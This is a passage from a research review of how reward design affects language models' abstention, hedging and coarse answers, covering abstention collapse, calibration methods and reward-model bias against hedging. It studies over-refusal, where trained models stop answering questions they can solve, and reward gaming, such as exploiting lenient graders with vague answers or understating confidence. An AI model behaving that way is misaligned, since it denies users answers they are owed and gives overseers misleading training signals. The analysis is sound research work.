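The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. But a quarter of a point was enough to raise Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78%.

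A reward can also fail to teach abstention. On open-ended math problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so there were no abstentions to reinforce. After training, it never abstained and got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong.

Showing a model examples of abstaining avoids that problem but can make it refuse too often on other questions. In R-Tuning, developers find questions the model can't answer and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. Gao and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B using NaturalQuestions, then tested it on multiple-choice science questions. The share it answered correctly fell from 81.7% to 10.3%, because it abstained on 87.8%. Wei and colleagues' R-Tuned model similarly abstained on 91.3% of grade-school math problems. Their model trained with three rewards abstained on 2.7% of those problems and got 84.6% right.

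### Why the pull toward the original model fails

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can fail to prevent this kind of collapse at the point where developers need it.

They treat each response as a decision whether to answer, followed by the answer itself. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers, and *m* the average score it earns by answering. If it is right with probability *q*, then *m* = (1 + λ)*q* − λ. Training changes the tendency to answer in proportion to

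*p*(1 − *p*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *v* is the log-odds of answering (the logarithm of *p* divided by 1 − *p*), *v*₀ is its value in the original model, and β is the strength of the pull toward that model. The *m* in the brackets is the reward signal and the other term is the pull. Both are multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times.

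As a model answers less often, the reward signal for answering weakens, because training can reward or penalize an answer only when the model gives one. The pull back toward the original model weakens too, because the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages over the trained model's current outputs, and a behavior that the model now rarely produces barely affects that average.

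The penalty is also limited. If the original model answered 88% of questions, the penalty for never answering is β times ln(1/0.12), or 2.1β. Typical values of β range from 0.001 to 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.1 points per question, while answering a hard question can lose several points.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for collapse, and within the class of models they analyze, removing any one of them prevents it:

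1. Answering every training question would lose points on average, which means that average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
2. All questions share the same mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and its confidence signal has a limited range.
3. Abstaining is something the model can choose to do during training.

The second condition explains why a model stops answering even easy questions. If each question had its own parameters, the model would learn to answer the easy ones and skip the hard ones. But when all questions share parameters, each error on a hard question also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones. By the time it could learn that answering easy questions is rewarded, it rarely answers them, so it gets little signal to do so.

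A collapsed model can recover by slowly learning to separate the questions worth answering from the rest. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how strongly it has to separate them, so recovery may come long after a normal training run would have ended.

Developers often use a bonus for randomness to keep a model exploring, but it weakens in the same way as the KL penalty's pull. Che and colleagues say that reversing the KL penalty would work better. The reversed penalty averages over the original model's responses, so it grows without limit as the trained model stops answering. This would keep the answer rate from falling to almost nothing.

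### A reward curve that looks like success

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard and 20% are easy, and the model has a 25% chance of getting a hard one right and a 95% chance of getting an easy one right. If a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, the model should answer only if it is at least 82% sure. Answering a hard question loses 3.13 points on average, and answering an easy one earns 0.73.

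| Policy | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 20% | 0.15 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0 |

A model that goes from answering everything to refusing everything gains 2.36 points, or 94% of the largest possible gain. Its reward rises steeply and then levels off near zero, much as it would if training had worked. Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time, so the curve keeps improving while the model answers fewer and fewer questions. To tell the two outcomes apart, a developer has to track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

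### How group scoring changes the penalty

GRPO adds a second problem when the model rarely answers. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. In a group with one wrong answer, scoring −4.5, and seven abstentions, this turns the wrong answer's score into −2.65. A single right answer among seven abstentions scores 1 and would become +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size, so the penalty of 4.5 acts like a penalty of 1.

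This moves the threshold from 82% to 50%. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the designer's rule, yet training pushes the model toward answering. When answers are more common, training pushes the model away from answering. In Che and colleagues' analysis, a model that can treat each question separately ends up answering such questions at a rate that depends on the number of samples per group rather than on the penalty.

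Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this distortion but doesn't prevent collapse. A common refinement, which discards groups with identical scores and samples new ones, doesn't prevent it either. The refinement makes each training step more effective but requires proportionally more answers per step, so the model collapses after generating the same number of answers as it would otherwise.

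### Easy questions that went silent

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5 models with short trivia questions. To meet the first condition, they made 80% of the training questions hard and 20% easy. They set the penalty at 4.5. The model's first output had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could directly read the probability that it would answer. They trained the whole model without dividing by the standard deviation, to rule out that step as a cause of collapse.

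The researchers ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times and tracked 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data. The median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. But when forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

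To find the cause, they repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the reward signal in the collapsed models was zero, and the pull toward the original model was below 0.0000000002. At the same step, the reward signal in the comparison run was 108. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions made the models stop answering the easy ones, and that the pull toward the original model did nothing to prevent it.

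A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, although the model initially answered only about half the questions it could. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it began answering again, and the median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many easy questions remained unanswered. The late recovery fits the theory, though one run can't show how typical it is.

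### Why some models avoided collapse

These results don't contradict Wei and colleagues' success with TruthRL. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so dividing by the standard deviation couldn't move the threshold. They also think its training data may not have met the first condition, since web pages make questions easier.

As a rough check of that explanation, the table uses the published numbers to compare each model's accuracy on the questions it attempted before training with the threshold implied by its rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns *a*, the threshold is (1 + *a*)/2.

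| Training run | Threshold | Attempts right before training | Abstained after training | Correct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B with web pages | 50% | 53% | 24% | 48.8% → 56.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B | 50% | 41% | 54% | 38.7% → 34.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 50% | 34% | 83% | 23.0% → 11.9% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, *a* = −0.25 | 37.5% | 48% | 7% | 44.8% → 46.4% |
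| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, *a* = 0 | 50% | 48% | 78% | 44.8% → 15% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, *a* = 0.3 | 65% | 48% | 100% | 44.8% → 0% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen 4B, *a* = 0.3 | 65% | 71% | 41% | 65.4% → 48.0% |

Models lost the most correct answers when their accuracy started below the threshold. A model that knows less should abstain more, so high abstention alone doesn't prove collapse. But Granite at *a* = 0 lost two-thirds of its correct answers, and Gao and colleagues' Qwen model lost about half. The rule-based checker in TruthRL fits the same explanation, because rejecting correct answers lowers measured accuracy.

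This is only suggestive, since the accuracy figures come from test questions and the condition concerns training questions. One version of Granite is also an exception. Jha and colleagues first taught it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, then trained it with an abstention reward of 0.1. Only 48% of its final attempts were right, below its threshold of 55%, yet it abstained just 5% of the time. Low accuracy may be necessary for collapse, as the theory says, but it isn't sufficient.

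The first condition is probably common. Few leading models scored above zero on the 2025 index that Ravikumar cites, with a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues show that training with that penalty would make a model with a negative score begin to abstain more often, if the model currently refuses whenever its confidence is below some fixed level.

### Tying the reward to what the model can answer

Jha and colleagues' remedy is to tune the abstention reward for each model, but one value can't suit questions of very different difficulty. Gao and colleagues instead set the reward using the model's own sampled answers to each question. If any of them is correct, they treat the question as solvable and score both errors and abstentions −1. If none is correct, they score abstentions 1 and errors −1.

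A model trained with this reward from the start answered 36.0% of NaturalQuestions correctly, less than the untrained model. The researchers therefore begin with a stage that uses ordinary right-or-wrong scoring for half of the questions. In that half, a group containing only errors and abstentions does not push the model toward abstaining. The other half keeps the model abstaining occasionally. When the researchers used right-or-wrong scoring for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned how.

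| Training | Llama 8B: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen 7B: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Three fixed rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL kept more correct answers than the fixed rewards, but it also made more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. For Llama, KARL scores higher at any penalty below 1.5. For Qwen, it scores higher only at penalties below about 0.75. At TruthRL's penalty of 1, the Qwen model that abstained on 83% of questions would therefore score higher than KARL. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because their reliability score gives more weight to coverage.

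The test for a solvable question is also easy to pass. If a model has a 10% chance of being right and answers eight times, it will get at least one right 57% of the time, and abstaining will then earn no more reward than a wrong answer. That rule may suit a trivia game, but it would be a poor one for medical advice.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the success rate among the model's attempts, which is more informative than whether any attempt succeeded. It keeps the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and leaves step 3 unchanged, then adds 1 − 2*s* to the result for each abstention, where *s* is the share of attempts that were right. Abstaining therefore gains a full point if every attempt failed and loses one if every attempt succeeded. The adjustment comes after step 3 because changing the reward itself would shift the group average and weaken the signal for rare correct answers.

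The benefit is hard to see so far. On a benchmark with many unanswerable questions, the method beat fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets, by a measure that combines how often a model abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are justified. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% and 72.7%. Each result comes from one run. On one dataset, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with the adjustment at 0.3 times its full size, and 55% at full size, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the method. Pan and colleagues compared only trained models, so the results don't show how many correct answers the training eliminated or how many errors it prevented.

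The adjustment also increases the push toward abstaining in groups that contain only errors and abstentions, the groups that Gao and colleagues blamed for the trap. It has no effect when every sample is an abstention, so it can't get the model to answer a question on which it already abstains every time.

Pan and colleagues also describe a method by Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) that first teaches a model to use a search tool when it can't answer from memory, and later replaces the search with an abstention. The attempt to search serves as the sign that the model lacks the answer.

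### Penalizing refusals of answerable questions

Sometimes a developer knows in advance which questions have an answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of questions, about 30% of which lacked necessary information. One example asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. On these incomplete questions, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing.

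For answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the researchers varied the penalty for refusing.

| Penalty for refusing an answerable question | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 32.4% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17.7% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 20.1% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 68.1% |

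Without a penalty, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered. With a penalty of 1, it refused those questions about as often as the untrained model did, but still refused seven times as many unanswerable ones. Learning to refuse did lower its accuracy on answerable questions, since a version trained only on those got more of them right (67.5%).

This reward scores refusing an answerable problem below getting it wrong, so a model that can't solve one should guess. That is reasonable for math problems, where a problem is unanswerable because the question leaves out information. It would be a bad rule for obscure facts, since a question can have an answer that the model has never learned. Liang and colleagues designed the method for incomplete questions and don't present it as a general cure for hallucination.

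### Answering everything and reporting confidence

Che and colleagues propose a fix that removes the third condition for collapse. During training, the model has to answer every question and report its confidence. After training, a separate program withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). A developer can change the penalty by moving this threshold, without retraining the model.

The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, but a correct answer earns 2 points instead of 1. With 1 point, the incentive to improve accuracy is proportional to the chance of being right, so a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence has no incentive to improve. Any value above 1 gives such a model some incentive.

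In a simulation with a penalty of 4.5 and a good internal signal of confidence, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. A model that could abstain during training ended up answering none. A model trained on confidence reports answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

They then trained the Qwen models this way on the same kind of mixture that had caused the collapse. For the smaller model, coverage (the share of easy questions on which confidence cleared the 82% threshold) rose from 47% to about 80%. Overall accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model, again in a single run, went from 42% coverage to 98%, with 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. Coverage and accuracy rose together, whereas under training with abstention, answers to the same kind of questions had stopped within ten steps. The published figures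 don't separately report the errors that would have passed the threshold, which is the number users would care about most.

In these experiments, a small added component estimated the model's confidence from its internal activity. Che and colleagues did not test confidence stated in text, and they cite evidence that such statements reflect how committed a model is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. The added component limited the results at the smaller scale, since the model began with only 47% coverage on questions that it got right more than 90% of the time.

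Their theory has limits too. The full proof for complete responses assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters, which isn't true of an ordinary language model, though the experiments show that such a model can still collapse. The proofs also leave out several features of commercial training systems, such as limits on how far one step can change the model. They tested only one family of models, on short questions, with mixtures they built to meet the first condition. They also restricted the decision to two symbols, so a model that can phrase refusals in many ways might behave differently.

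The repair also depends on a grader that marks each answer right or wrong. Che and colleagues warn that a judge who gives credit for hedged answers would weaken the incentive to report honest confidence. Under any proper score, a grader that accepted "the 1940s" as readily as "1947" would reward the vaguer answer.

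## Letting a model give a coarser answer when it is unsure

A program that withholds every answer below a confidence threshold also withholds less detailed information the model could have given correctly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so all three dates were wrong but had the right year. Answering "1958" would have avoided the error and still told the user the year.

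### Honest and self-serving coarseness

People regularly adjust their answers in this way, as the experiments on memory reports found. The coarser answer is often the best available to an unsure speaker who wants to be truthful. If the speaker is sure only of the year, a specific day would probably be wrong, and "possibly May 19" would point the listener to a day the speaker has little reason to prefer. "I don't know" would leave out the year. "1958" is true and tells the listener everything the speaker reliably knows.

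When a speaker gives a date only as "1958", the listener will usually infer that the speaker doesn't know the day. If the speaker does know it, the answer is true but misleading. Whether the answer is honest therefore depends on whether the speaker could have been more precise.

A coarse answer is honest if it is the most specific one the model is confident enough to give. It is self-serving if the model was confident enough to give a narrower answer but gave the broader one because the scoring favored it. To tell them apart, a developer can ask for the exact dates anyway and grade them. Suppose the model is supposed to give exact dates whenever they are at least 80% likely to be right. Withholding them was reasonable if they turn out to be right 20% of the time, but not if they are right 95% of the time. Even then, the model may have withheld them because it underestimated its own accuracy,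 so the developer also has to check whether the scoring rewarded broader answers.

### Grading at several levels of detail

Ordinary grading marks "1958" wrong if the answer key has a full date. Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA QA, a test in which each question has a list of correct answers from narrow to broad. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. They made these lists for 12,452 questions by having a language model write the broader answers.

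The test scores both accuracy and informativeness. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any answer on the list. For informativeness, the narrowest answer earns 1 point, and each step toward a coarser answer multiplies the credit by *e*^−λ. If λ is 0.69, each step halves the credit, so a model gains by going one level coarser only if that more than doubles its chance of being right.

Some broad answers deserve no credit. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without seeing the name in the question, such as "Earth" for Fiona Lewis's birthplace. They checked a sample by hand and found that about 6% of the examples included a trivial answer among the correct ones, such as "a music label" for the label that represents a singer.

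They also proposed a method called DRAG for producing coarser answers. The model answers a question several times, and a second prompt is used to find what the answers have in common. For PaLM 2-M, a Google model of the time, this cut errors from 50% to about 36%. Letting the model say "I don't know" cut errors by about as much, but it then abstained on 20% of questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. Correct but coarse answers made up 20% of the total with DRAG and 5% with abstention.

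Exact correct answers fell from about 45% to 37% with DRAG (calculated by subtraction), so some of the broader answers replaced exact ones that were already right. Abstention had a similar drawback.

With DRAG, accuracy held up even on little-known people and places, where the share of exact answers dropped steeply. Yona and colleagues conclude that models contain some information about rare subjects, but in less detail. They acknowledge, however, that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian. Their check for trivial answers wouldn't catch that guess, since it depends on the name.

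### Deleting claims with a guarantee

A month later, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, made long answers less specific by deleting claims. GPT-4 split its own answer into claims, and each claim's score depended on how many of five further answers repeated it. A program then deleted every claim that scored below a threshold, and GPT-4 combined the remaining claims into a text.

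They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on past cases to limit errors on new ones. Suppose a designer has 99 questions with checked answers and wants at least 80% of edited answers to contain no false claims. For each question, the designer finds the lowest threshold such that it and any higher threshold leave only true claims, then sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 80th. If a new question comes from the same source, its own threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the chosen one, in which case the edited answer contains no false claims.

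The guarantee would hold even if the confidence scores were random, but the program would delete far more. It requires new questions to resemble the old ones, and whoever checks the claims has to define what counts as true. It also holds only on average, so a model could meet an 80% target by being right about famous people 95% of the time and about obscure people much less often.

The guarantee doesn't cover how much text is left, and an empty answer counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the outputs may be uninformative or even empty. In their tests, on 50 prompts of each kind, the losses were moderate. Removing about half of the claims in biographies raised the share without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. On questions typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 points, and on math problems, removing about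 a tenth produced a similar gain.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims by hand and counted subjective ones as correct. Counting them this way is harmless when editing finished answers, but a model trained on such labels could fill its answers with opinions.

Deletion can also remove useful details entirely. The edited biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost both his date and place of birth. If an answer consists of one claim, deleting it is the same as abstaining. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) later adapted the calibration to keep more of the answer, but their method still removes claims instead of rewording them.

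### Widening a set of answers

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, kept the statistical guarantee but broadened the claim instead of deleting it. Their method has five steps:

1. A model answers the same question 100 times.
2. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. The most common group forms the first set. The program then adds the groups closest to it in meaning, so that each new set contains the previous one.
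4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that should fit every answer in the set and none of the others.
5. Questions with known answers determine how many of the 100 answers the set has to cover.

For example, a model asked for the largest US city might answer Los Angeles most often, and sometimes New York or Chicago. The first set gives "Los Angeles". Adding New York gives "a coastal city", which covers both but excludes Chicago. The third step puts closeness before frequency. If the model's most common answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, the program adds 2019 before 2016, even if the model said 2016 more often, because a claim about neighboring years is easier to put into words.

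To set the amount of widening, the designer chooses an acceptable error rate, say 50%. For each possible setting, from covering one answer to covering all 100, the designer runs a statistical test on the calibration questions to see whether an error rate above 50% can be ruled out. The designer can use the narrowest setting that passes. The error rate on new questions will then be at most 50%, unless the calibration questions were unrepresentative by chance.

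This kind of test works even if a broader claim is sometimes less accurate than a narrower one, which matters because GPT-4o's broader claims don't always follow from its narrower ones. The other assumptions are the same as Mohri and Hashimoto's: new questions have to resemble the calibration questions, and the error rate is an average over questions. The error rate also depends on the grader used.

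### A small model against GPT-4o

Jiang and colleagues report that their method let a 7-billion-parameter model (listed in their experiments as Llama 3 8B) beat GPT-4o in factuality on SimpleQA by answering less specifically. GPT-4o gets 38.2% of these questions right when it has to give the exact answer. When the small model's answers were made broad enough, a larger share of its claims counted as correct.

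This is largely because the grader was told not to mark an answer wrong for being too general. If the correct answer is "Lion", the grader should accept "Something", and if the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, it should accept "Somebody wrote it". A program that replied "something" to every question would beat both models. The comparison therefore shows that broad claims are more often true than exact ones, which follows from the rules of probability, but it doesn't show that the small model knows more than GPT-4o.

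GPT-4o also wrote the small model's broader claims, although its instructions were to summarize that model's beliefs without correcting them. A fairer test would put GPT-4o's own 100 answers through the same procedure and compare the two models at the same level of detail, and GPT-4o would probably do better.

The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that a designer can choose the error rate. On new questions, the error rate stayed just within the promised limit. Jiang and colleagues take this closeness to the limit as a sign that the method avoids trivially true answers. This is weak evidence, because a method that gave exact answers to some questions and the answer "something" to the rest could also end up close to the limit.

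The paper's measure of informativeness, which estimates how surprising a claim is given the question, is better evidence. It fell steadily as the sets widened, so the method produced a range of intermediate answers. When simply told to make its claims vaguer until it was sure enough, Llama instead tended to jump straight to "someone" or "something".

### Broadening the doubtful claims in a long answer

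In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Other telescopes had taken such pictures years earlier, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake came to light. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) note in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that the claim would have been true without "very first". Deleting the whole claim would also have removed the accurate information that the telescope had taken pictures of such a planet.

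Their method, selective abstraction, has four stages:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into short claims.
3. It states its confidence in each claim. For claims below a threshold, it writes a ladder of broader versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and states its confidence in each. A program keeps the narrowest version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if there is none.
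4. The model turns the remaining claims back into a text.

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same kind fit a claim. If *k* out of *n* people fit it, its information is

1 − log *k* / log *n*

Wikidata, an online database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On Skipper's logarithmic measure, divided by log *n* so that it runs from 0 to 1, "born in London" has an information value of 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" zero.

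As the threshold rises, the answer loses information and the share of unsupported claims tends to fall. Goren and colleagues plot one against the other and calculate the area under the curve, where a smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Broadening doubtful claims instead of deleting them reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact prompts across five models. With the same amount of information left, an adapted version of DRAG had a higher share of unsupported claims than broadening did, by 16 percentage points on biographies and 26 on LongFact.

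An answer with fewer errors isn't always more useful. The last columns of the table come from a separate test, in which judges compared 20 pairs of answers per model without knowing which was which.

| Model | Area, deleting (biographies) | Area, broadening (biographies) | Broadened answer preferred | Original preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
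| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The judges were language models, and their majority verdict matched a person's on 25 of 30 pairs. GPT-5.2 had the largest proportional gain on the curve but was the only model whose original answers the judges preferred. In many of those pairs, both answers were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Coarsening seems to help most when a model makes many mistakes. Newer models that make fewer mistakes than GPT-5.2 may gain even less from it, at least on questions like these.

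### One biography at three thresholds

Goren and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for a biography of the film director George Cukor, who was born in New York in July 1899 and died in 1983.

| Threshold | Claims supported | Information left | Birth | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 30% | 100% | August 4, 1899, St. Paul, Minnesota | August 11, 1993, Beverly Hills, aged 94 |
| 75 | 62% | 68% | The 1890s, St. Paul, Minnesota | August 11, 1993, Beverly Hills, aged 94 |
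| 98 | 83% | 18% | The 1890s | "An older adult" at the end of his life |

At the middle threshold, accuracy rises by 32 points and information falls by 32. The percentages fit 13 supported claims out of 43 in the original and 21 out of 34 afterwards, so broadening probably made some false claims true, as it did with the birth date. Moving from the middle to the highest threshold adds only another 22 points of accuracy and removes another 50 points of information. Most of the statements left in the biography would then fit almost any film director.

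The table also shows why a designer can't treat stated confidence as a probability. Every claim that passed the middle threshold had a stated confidence above 75%, but Wikipedia supported only 62% of them. A few of the others may be true but missing from Wikipedia. The wrong date of death stayed in because the model's stated confidence in it was high.

Goren and colleagues therefore also choose the threshold by calibration. They find the lowest threshold at which each claim in a set of checked answers is true, then pick a value high enough to meet the target error rate. In repeated tests, the average error rate was close to the target.

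Their proof assumes that claims are interchangeable, as Mohri and Hashimoto assume for whole questions. The assumption is less plausible for claims, because when one claim about an obscure person is difficult, the others tend to be too. A designer therefore learns less about future errors from forty claims in one biography than from forty claims in forty biographies.

### What happens if the coarsening is trained

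Most of these methods edit the answers of a model that has already been trained, so they don't reward the model for being vague. Developers may want to train models to give coarser answers when unsure instead, because editing is slow. With gpt-oss-120b, selective abstraction took 281 seconds per answer, versus 109 seconds without editing. Yona and colleagues suggest using DRAG as a reward for training.

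The obvious objection is that the model would learn to exploit selective abstraction, because it states its own confidence and writes its own series of broader claims. If the reward depended only on errors, the model could understate its confidence, or write a series that goes directly from an exact date to a century, skipping the year and the decade.

Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 of their widened answers, then had it rewrite other claims at rising levels of required confidence. The rewrites were often sensible. The founding date of the United States stayed at July 4, 1776 throughout, while "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" became "in the year 1994". At the next level, however, Díaz was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The number of one-day internationals that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played became "a positive integer". For Tim Whitnall,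 the model wrote that no information about his birthdate was available, presenting its own uncertainty as a fact about the world's records. These failures came from imitating examples, and a reward from a grader that accepts "something" as an answer would encourage them.

The best reply is to measure specificity and reward it. Suppose a true claim scores its information value and a false one scores zero. "Born in London", if true, then scores 1.42 times as much as "born in England". A model that is 60% sure of London should broaden its answer only if it is more than 85% sure of England. The model would lower its expected reward if it understated its confidence or left out useful intermediate levels of detail. "Is a person" would score zero. If the designer also wants to subtract points for errors, the penalty has to shrink with the credit, or the vaguest answer can again score highest, as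 it did with the birth-date scores.

This reply depends on the measurements being accurate. When Goren and colleagues compared the Wikidata values with estimates by an AI annotator that could search the web, the average difference was 0.135. That is larger than the gap between the values for London and England, although some errors would affect both claims equally and cancel out. Training would also reward a model for making claims whose information the database overestimates.

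A second difficulty is that the formula counts how many people a claim rules out, even if the claim doesn't help answer the question. "Born on a Tuesday" rules out about six people in seven, but it is little use to someone who asked for a year. GRANOLA's lists avoid this by giving credit only for answers to the question, though they apply the same discount to every step, large or small. A designer could combine the two by having a separate model write the list for each question and basing the discount for each step on how many of the possible answers it leaves open. The model in training would then have no control over which broader answers were available or how much credit they earned.

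## What training on human preferences does to hedging and refusal

Most chatbots go through RLHF as well as any training that penalizes errors. If the people who compare responses tend to pick the more confident one, RLHF will push a model to give more definite answers, which could offset some of the error penalty's pressure to say less.

### Raters and reward models prefer plain answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets in which raters had chosen between responses. They looked for phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I think it's", and phrases that strengthen one, such as "I'm certain". Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore preferred plain answers to emphatic ones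 and liked hedged answers least.

These gaps are small, and some hedged responses may have lost because they were wrong. But a reward model trained on the same data showed much larger gaps. When Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. They also found that the versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before RLHF used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, while the RLHF versions did the opposite.

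In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses and had reward models rate them. The models favored higher stated confidence whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking, on questions about math, general knowledge and common sense. They hedged some answers by starting them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". An accurate reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

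A model trained on such rewards scores higher when it omits "I'm not entirely sure", whether or not it is sure. This is evidence against the prediction that training makes models hedge. But the tests changed only the wording of answers, not their content, so they don't show whether the same reward models would score "1947" higher than "the 1940s".

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. So the models already contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but their bias against hedging had masked it.

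*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can strengthen another. For example, older reward models favored long responses, and developers chose training data to stop this. Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones penalize length and sometimes pick a concise wrong solution over a long correct one. Length is also connected to hedging, because models tend to qualify and elaborate more when they are unsure, according to work that *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews. A reward that discourages long answers may therefore also discourage hedges, while encouraging a model to leave things out.

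*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The test doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, but a model under strong pressure to say less would have hedged or declined more often.

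### How people read a missing hedge

Raters may prefer plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, because they are easier to read, but users take them as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time both when the opening was plain and when it expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

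In a second experiment, people played 50 rounds and learned their result after each one. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up instead scored zero. For one group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but strongly worded. For another, five of the first 20 were right but hedged. The wording of all the later answers fit whether they were right or wrong.

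| Group | Performance in the first 20 rounds | Performance in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Some wrong answers sounded sure | 76% | 86% |
| Some right answers sounded unsure | 66% | 98% |

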